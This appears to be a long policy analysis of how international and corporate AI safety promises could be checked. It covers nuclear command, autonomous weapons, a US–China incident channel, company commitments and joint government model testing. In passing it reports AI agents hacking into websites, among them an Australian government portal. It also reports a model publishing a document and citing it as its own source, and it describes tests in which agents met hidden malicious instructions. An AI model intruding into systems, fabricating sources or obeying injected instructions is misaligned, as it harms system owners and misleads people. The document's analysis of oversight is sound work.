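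It is also hard to know what Xi agreed to. VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Xi calls only in general terms for AI to remain under human control. The White House had not yet published its readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit. Lipson's warning about informal promises applies here because the two governments have no agreed text to consult if they later disagree about what "major" meant.

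### Why nobody outside can check

Human control of a weapon can depend on an officer's orders, training and time to decide, which neither satellite images nor a reading of the software's code would reveal. Two command centres could have the same staff, screens and software, yet in one the duty officer compares the software's advice with other evidence and often rejects it, while in the other the officer has orders to approve whatever the software ranks first.

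Even where the code matters, foreign experts would have to read it and then confirm that the same version was running during a crisis, although an update can replace it in minutes. A government would also be reckless to let them read it, since anyone who understands how a warning system tells real attacks from false alarms knows how to fool it. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about openness.

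Outsiders have missed such a system before. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union brought into service Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would have made the final decision. Perimeter became widely known in the West only in the early 1990s, when people with inside knowledge described it. Exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme also depended on insiders talking.

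Governments probably have little temptation to break the promise about the final decision, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. The three Western governments presented their 2022 promise as a continuation of existing policy, so Downs and colleagues would consider it shallow. The temptation is stronger in early warning, which the Biden–Xi wording does not mention. A missile can arrive within half an hour, and a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has reason to save every minute.

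Outsiders have somewhat more evidence about a country whose legislature questions its generals. In December 2024 the US Congress put a similar principle on human action in nuclear decisions into its annual defence law, which gives its members grounds to ask how the armed forces apply it. Foreign governments hear only the answers officials give in public, and they have no such source for China.

### The Political Declaration

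In February 2023 the United States launched a broader set of promises that is not legally binding, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By the end of 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed it, including most American allies but not China or Russia.

Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and train staff not to trust the software too readily. They should also define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Most of this is good engineering practice that an army would want anyway, but an army in a hurry might still skip the testing without anyone abroad knowing.

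The first version of the main international declaration on military AI also repeated the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons. The United States removed that sentence when it revised the text in November 2023. Dozens of states then signed up, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons, so the sentence would have committed few of them to anything. But its removal lets a government endorse the declaration without saying anything about nuclear command.

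The reporting duty is weaker than the one for biological weapons. Governments are supposed to publicise their commitment and release "appropriate" information on how they carry it out, but the declaration sets no form or deadline and creates no secretariat to collect the information. Representatives of the endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups to exchange experience. These exchanges can help a small defence ministry that has never tested an AI system, but sceptical outsiders would need information they can compare from year to year, which even the biological weapons returns provide.

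### Two more years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone switches it on. That person may not know what, when or where it will strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a person steers them and decides when to fire.

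Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations.

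*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Løvold (2026), describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still gave governments a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to both. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Swiss broadcaster RTS also reported American and Russian opposition to binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

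A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Any one party can block the result in 2028 as well, a weakness that an Associated Press report carried by WFTV also noted.

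A binding treaty would have settled what the law forbids, but checking compliance would still have been difficult. Even the limits on use that Vaynman and Volpe recommend are hard to check here, because outsiders can see that a drone has hit a lorry but not whether a person or the software chose it. The same aircraft may follow a pilot's commands and then, after a change of settings, pick its own targets later the same day.

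Wreckage and radio signals provide clues about whether a person controlled a weapon. If a drone keeps following a moving vehicle after jamming has cut its link to the operator, software is probably guiding it, though a person may have picked the vehicle before the link failed. In 2021 UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which they classed as autonomous weapons, had taken part in attacks on retreating forces in Libya the year before. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve each attack. There is not enough public evidence to determine whether an operator approved the attacks in Libya.

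### The case for promises that cost nothing

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue for confidence-building measures. They worry more about wars that neither side wants than about governments cheating on treaties. If a software fault turns an uncrewed boat towards a foreign warship, the warship's captain may think the boat's government ordered the turn. They therefore suggest an agreement on autonomous vehicles modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for manoeuvring near one another. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review incidents, and dangerous encounters became less common, although relations between the governments were also improving at first.

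They also propose that nuclear powers promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Outsiders would have a better chance of checking this than a promise about software, because they can watch for test flights, sea trials and unusual submarines. However, they might not know what a given drone was carrying.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, 2023) came out of a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It discusses crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, published descriptions of AI systems, marks showing where a picture or text came from, joint exercises to find weaknesses in models, and sharing data and tests. Several of these need the cooperation of the companies that build the models, which would be unusual for an arms control measure. OpenAI had an interest in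 recommending voluntary measures, but that is no reason to think a hotline would fail.

Critics object that promises are easy to make. As with the 100 identical declarations in the earlier example, a government that had handed its early warning to software would promise human control just as readily as one that had not. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) argue in *Decoding Intentions* that signals about AI are more believable when the sender would be worse off for breaking its word or has already committed resources to keeping it.

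The objection is right about promises that a state would gain by breaking, but it is much weaker where both sides want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals without any penalty for lying, because neither wants to crash. An agreement to exchange emergency telephone numbers works the same way, and a promise to keep the final nuclear decision under human control nearly does. States have more reason to break a promise about autonomous weapons, because an army whose drones react faster than the enemy's would want to keep that advantage.

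Promises that are easy to make can also matter inside the government that makes them. An officer who thinks a contractor's system leaves too little time for judgement can cite what the president told Xi. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

### The American–Chinese channel

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, each government published a list of results.

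The Chinese and American texts contain the same two AI items but name the technology differently. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and claims that both leaders agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

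The name could matter if the governments ever argue about what the channel is for. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude an ordinary program that disables a power station. Trump evidently means AI in general, so the difference in meaning is probably harmless for now.

Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* by Berkowitz (2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* by Stan (2026). That wording would have been a little more precise, though each government decides for itself what threatens its security. In The Straits Times'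 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

It matters who answers a crisis line, because lines to Beijing have failed for political reasons. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China and the United States agreed to revive it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made little use of it afterwards. A separate military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

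Progress on AI has mostly consisted of speeches. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November the channel should let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

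Both governments have also limited what they are willing to share. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was well ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift into global governance, in which China wants the United Nations to have a central role.

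A modest start may therefore be the only realistic one. At a discussion reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommended "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin by exchanging limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would give officials practice using the channel before they need it, though neither side would learn much from the information itself.

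### Two older promises to warn

In September 1971, eight years after they set up their first hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the situations in which they would have to use it. The other agreement in the table followed the Chernobyl disaster.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | Early notification convention, 1986 | US–China channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a warning | An unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if there is a risk of war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | An "AI incident", undefined |
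| Who warns whom | Each government warns the other | The state responsible warns those that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA | The two governments, with details unpublished |
| How soon | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Not stated |

The 1971 agreement's warning rule is worth copying because it covers events that the sender cannot explain, so a government can give a warning without first admitting a mistake. The side whose weapon is involved must also do everything it can to make the weapon harmless. For AI, this would mean shutting down a runaway agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often online) before working out who was at fault.

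The history of the 1986 convention mostly shows the importance of sensors. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials began questioning Moscow. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening. The convention that followed requires a state to give the time, place and nature of such an accident, even if a private company runs the plant.

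A legal duty has not always produced a warning. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak nuclear site. Russia denied that an accident had taken place, and no government formally notified the others. A state could stay silent without clearly breaking the convention, because it covers only releases that could matter for safety in another country, and the state where the release happened is the first to judge whether it could.

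Both agreements also cover events that a government is likely to hear about quickly, because armies closely watch their warheads and nuclear plants have alarms and a regulator. But AI developers may be the only ones who know what their agents did, and sometimes even they find out late.

### An agent on an Australian government portal

In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The American–Chinese arrangement would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it, but the case is a good test of the idea because the agents could hack a Chinese ministry in the same way. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that either government would know how to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

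How useful a warning is depends on when the agent got in, when the company found out, and when the company told a government. Suppose an American developer's AI agent enters the Chinese foreign ministry's files on 1 June. The developer notices on 20 June while reading old logs, and informs Washington on 30 June after its lawyers have reviewed the incident. If Washington calls Beijing within the hour, it has kept a promise to warn "immediately", but Beijing still learns of the intrusion 29 days late. Beijing may have found the intruder itself in the second week and blamed American intelligence.

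Better hotlines would shorten only the last hour of that delay. The 19 days before discovery depend on how carefully the developer monitors its agents, and the next ten days depend on what the law requires of it. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an incident in which an agent only opened some government files might not qualify.

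Government networks record who opened which file, so a victim can sometimes detect an AI agent's intrusion on its own, as Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl. But the source of an intrusion can be harder to trace than the source of fallout. The agent may work through rented computers in a third country, and the victim may learn only that someone got in.

Beijing would also be suspicious of the warning, because a spy agency whose operation had failed would claim an accident just as an honest government would. Washington could make the claim more believable by giving Beijing the agent's logs, although these might reveal how the model works, or by announcing in advance when the company would shut the agent down. If the intrusions stopped at that minute, Beijing would know that Washington had found the right agent, but not whether somebody had sent it deliberately.

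A government's warning about an AI incident is easier to believe if it comes before the victim has discovered the incident. A government that waits until the victim complains looks as if it had hoped to keep the matter quiet. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to want their companies to report incidents quickly, and to agree in advance on a few examples of what counts as one. An obvious first example would be an AI agent entering another government's network without permission, whether or not it did any damage.

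## Public reports on the safety promises of AI companies

Governments depend on developers for most of what they know about frontier AI. The US government, for example, can warn China about a runaway AI agent only after the developer has reported it to US officials. Since 2023, governments have collected safety promises from AI companies and have largely left the companies to report whether they keep them.

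| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | 16 companies, mostly American | 16 companies at first, from North America, Europe and Asia | No fixed list, since any eligible organisation may report |
| What they promised | Testing, security and openness about new models | Limits on severe risks, and no model that exceeds them | To describe how they follow a G7 code of conduct |
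| What they must publish | The abilities, limits and risks of new models | A safety framework, then an account of how they apply it | Answers to a questionnaire, with yearly updates |
| Who reads it | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though home governments may get more detail | The OECD, which summarises the answers but does not verify them |
| What follows silence | Nothing | No formal penalty | The company's name is missing from a web page |

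### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and pictures, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two of the eight commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI against problems such as cancer.

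Only the commitment on public reporting requires a company to publish anything about its conduct. The reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The first seven companies' promises applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". In September the wording changed to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version makes clear whether the threshold rises with each new release.

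After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments were separate from it and nobody cancelled them. It is unclear whether companies that have said nothing since still consider themselves bound.

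### Thirty questions for 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of them, for example, cover the promise to protect model weights: whether a company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and restricts access to employees who need it. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it met. Leaks and press reports did not count.

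Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the vague promises left a lot of room for judgement.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed table. The difference comes from Palantir, which is one of 11 companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the table.

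A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it without saying so publicly. Which is more likely depends on how often companies that keep the promise publish evidence of it. Suppose 10 of the 16 companies protect their weights well, but only three of those 10 describe their precautions, because the details could help a thief. Thirteen companies then score zero, although seven of them have kept their promise.

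A company that rewards outsiders for finding flaws wants people to hear about it, so a zero on this commitment is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero on security. If 10 of 16 companies offered rewards and nine of them advertised, seven companies would score zero, and six of those would have broken their promise. In the study, eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34.4%.

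The need for secrecy does not justify every gap in companies' security reporting. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments for research. These disclosures presumably gave thieves little help, and other companies could have published as much.

High scores can mislead as well. The companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a useful step even when their other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got its point for child protection because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

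The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better. This would fit the argument by Downs and colleagues that states tend to choose promises they can easily keep.

### Seoul: a document with a deadline

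At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House promises, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). The others included xAI, Samsung, the French developer Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to decide when a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If it could not keep a model below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy it. It also promised to publish a framework explaining these decisions before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and then to report publicly on how it applied the framework, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information. It could share further details privately with its home government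 and other trusted bodies.

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit was easier to monitor than most of the White House promises, because outsiders could check whether a document had appeared. By the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu had not. xAI published a draft and said that a final version would follow within three months, but took about six. Campaigners and journalists noticed the delay, but no government penalised xAI for it.

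Judging the quality of a framework is harder because each company sets its own threshold. One developer could promise to stop if its model gave a novice noticeable help with a biological weapon, and another only if the model could guide the novice through every step. Both would keep the Seoul promise. The Paris Agreement has the same weakness, since each country chooses its own climate target.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

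Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The company promised in it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if others carried on, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Critics replied that its pledge to pause had been meant for exactly this situation. A developer far ahead of its competitors can pause with little to lose, so a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close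 behind.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, and governments have often made the same one. But the superpowers that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 did so on the condition that the others also refrained, and a company could likewise promise to pause if its main competitors did. The critics are right that the original pledge seemed to offer more than a conditional pause. Anyone who relied on it, such as a legislator who thought regulation could wait, had to rethink their plans.

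Anthropic announced the revision and outsiders could compare the two versions, so it was not cheating in the sense of the earlier examples. Publishing a policy lets outsiders see when a company weakens it, but does not stop the company from doing so. Because the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, a developer that loosens its framework can also reduce what the commitments require of it.

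Companies can also add promises freely. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour by its models more systematically, even when it harms nobody, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one of the six cases it disclosed, a model had put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. Such reports contain information that outsiders could not have obtained. But OpenAI decides what to include, so readers cannot tell whether there were more than six cases.

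### Reports to the OECD

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Companies signed the other two sets of promises but not this code. Instead, organisations describe how their practices compare with the code through a reporting framework that the OECD opened in February 2025.

The first version of the Hiroshima questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how a company identifies risks and what it does after an incident. The OECD publishes the answers in full. On its web page of submitted reports, the OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that filing one does not certify compliance with the code. This is similar to the arrangement for biological weapons returns, except that every company's report is public.

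The first round produced 25 reports. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 and found that larger technology firms paid more attention to risks for society as a whole and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Some developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Few organisations had made much progress on technical marks for AI-generated content, which is another reason to distrust the 92% in the White House scores. Several participants said that writing the report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives, much as diplomats had learned about their own laboratories by filling in the biological weapons forms.

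Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten did both. Some organisations wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it. Bogen and colleagues also found it unclear who the reports were for, and recommended stronger verification of their contents.

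The OECD introduced a simpler version of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework in May 2026. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the new version has more questions with fixed answers and separates developers of models from companies that build on or use them. These changes should make reports easier to compare, though companies can still answer inaccurately. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to file.

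By the end of November 2026 the OECD's list contained 35 second-round reports. Sixteen came from organisations that had taken part in the first round, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and probably Google (one American entry is missing its name). Amazon had not filed again, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia had never filed. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek can't take part, because eligibility is limited to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or a related partnership, or that have adopted the OECD's AI principles.

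Most of the 19 newcomers are small firms or users of AI, including the operator of the Paris metro. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models, is an exception. The new reports therefore add little to what outsiders know about the most powerful models. The OECD has begun to analyse the new answers, and its *Governing agentic AI* deals with how organisations supervise AI agents. Even brief answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on this subject would be useful after the incidents of 2026.

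### Who gives the grades

Participants in the first round of Hiroshima reporting strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, fearing that it would penalize honest companies and discourage others from joining. This danger is real because reporting is voluntary, and a company that gets a poor grade can stop filing. FATF, by contrast, can rate countries harshly because its reviewers can finish a report without the country's help.

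Outside groups grade the companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has a panel of experts do this using public documents and a questionnaire. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute's position may influence which subjects it examines, but readers can judge the published evidence for themselves. As with the White House scores, a company may get a bad grade partly because it disclosed little.

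Company reports can also omit a subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excluded unlisted companies, including several leading developers, which tend to write more about misalignment. Even so, the result is a reason not to let companies choose which risks to report. Saeri and colleagues recommend that all companies report on a standard set of risks, with additions that depend on a company's industry and its role in AI.

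### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the earlier White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

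Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, and the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

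The main advance on the promises of 2023 is the external auditor, who will examine the company's own records. But Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common testing method. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still find those audits useful. However, financial auditors apply shared accounting standards, publish their opinion and risk a lawsuit if they are careless. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish them.

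On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the dates that the force's members and the six companies agreed on when they met on 3 December.

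| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the external auditor and announced how they will put the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for the controls and held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has not named an auditor by January, journalists can ask why. The order of the steps is odd, though, because the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. Until the companies agree on those standards, an auditor can do little more than confirm that a company follows its own rules.

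The administration has been less open about its separate scheme for examining new models before release. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether a company meets the standard.

### Where the law requires a report

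Some governments now require developers to report on safety. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, document their work and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public sees only part of what developers report. Saeri and colleagues note that the act relies on notices to users and technical documents for regulators, and does not require companies to publish a general account of the AI risks they face or create.

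California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to making the Seoul promises legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a statute too.

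Under such a law, failing to publish a report is itself a violation, so a regulator does not have to guess whether a missing document means a broken promise. A false report is also riskier for the company, particularly since California protects employees who reveal serious risks. But the maximum fine there is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The threat of a public lawsuit probably deters such a company more than the fine.

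California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but not for openly loosening them first. To prevent such loosening, the law would have to set the safety standard itself.

Compulsory reporting may still change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions and then cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. The result is encouraging, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because a company can work out its emissions from its fuel bills, while there is no equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is.

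The American state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025). He also told federal regulators to consider a national reporting standard that would override the states' rules. A national standard could require more than California does, but the order calls for "minimally burdensome" regulation.

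## Peer review between governments on AI

A regulator can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but no other government is responsible for checking whether the regulator does its job. Peer review could fill this gap, but it does not yet exist for AI. Governments already have some of the components, including institutes that test models together and a treaty with a reporting requirement.

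### Three joint tests

In November 2024, governments founded a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not from China.

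In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they recorded for the model on two public tests.

| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
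| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The three teams' maths scores at first differed by more than five percentage points, although all of them had shown the model eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the text and how long an answer it allowed. A program that cuts the model off too early marks a correct calculation as wrong.

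The gap of more than nine points in reading comprehension arose because the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, while the others gave basic ones. Both approaches are legitimate, but the choice between them could determine whether a developer has kept a promise. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on this test, the American result would trigger the rule and the British result would not.

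So two governments can nearly reproduce each other's findings if they share their code and records. This was an easy case, however, because both tests were probably too simple for the model and each team could download the same weights. Even after the correction, the British and American maths scores differed by slightly more than their margins of error can explain.

The other nine members ran a second and third exercise without the United States. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks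 and the other in 23%.

Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages, so this part checked the grading more than it independently repeated the tests. The graders did not always agree on what counted as safe. For example, they debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name.

In a second part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking tasks, starting from the same settings and then varying them. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in only some of its ten attempts at each. Two governments that each try such a task once will often get different results by chance, so they need to compare averages over many attempts.

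The published accounts of this part of the testing contradict each other. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, states that "Model F" became less accurate when the testers made its output more random, while "Model E" was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the reverse. The institutes did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out which account is right.

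The network has since agreed on some methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in July, which covers the settings and scoring rules that testers need to align. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data in ordinary use, and Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes a plan to explore coordinated evaluations. All of this work examines models and methods. It could supply evidence for a review of a government's conduct, but nobody uses it for that yet.

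### Who lets the testers in

The British and American institutes have also tested models together before release. In late 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests on subjects such as biology and hacking, and the two then compared findings. This gave them a broader picture of each model, but it was a weaker check on each other's results than if both had run the same tests.

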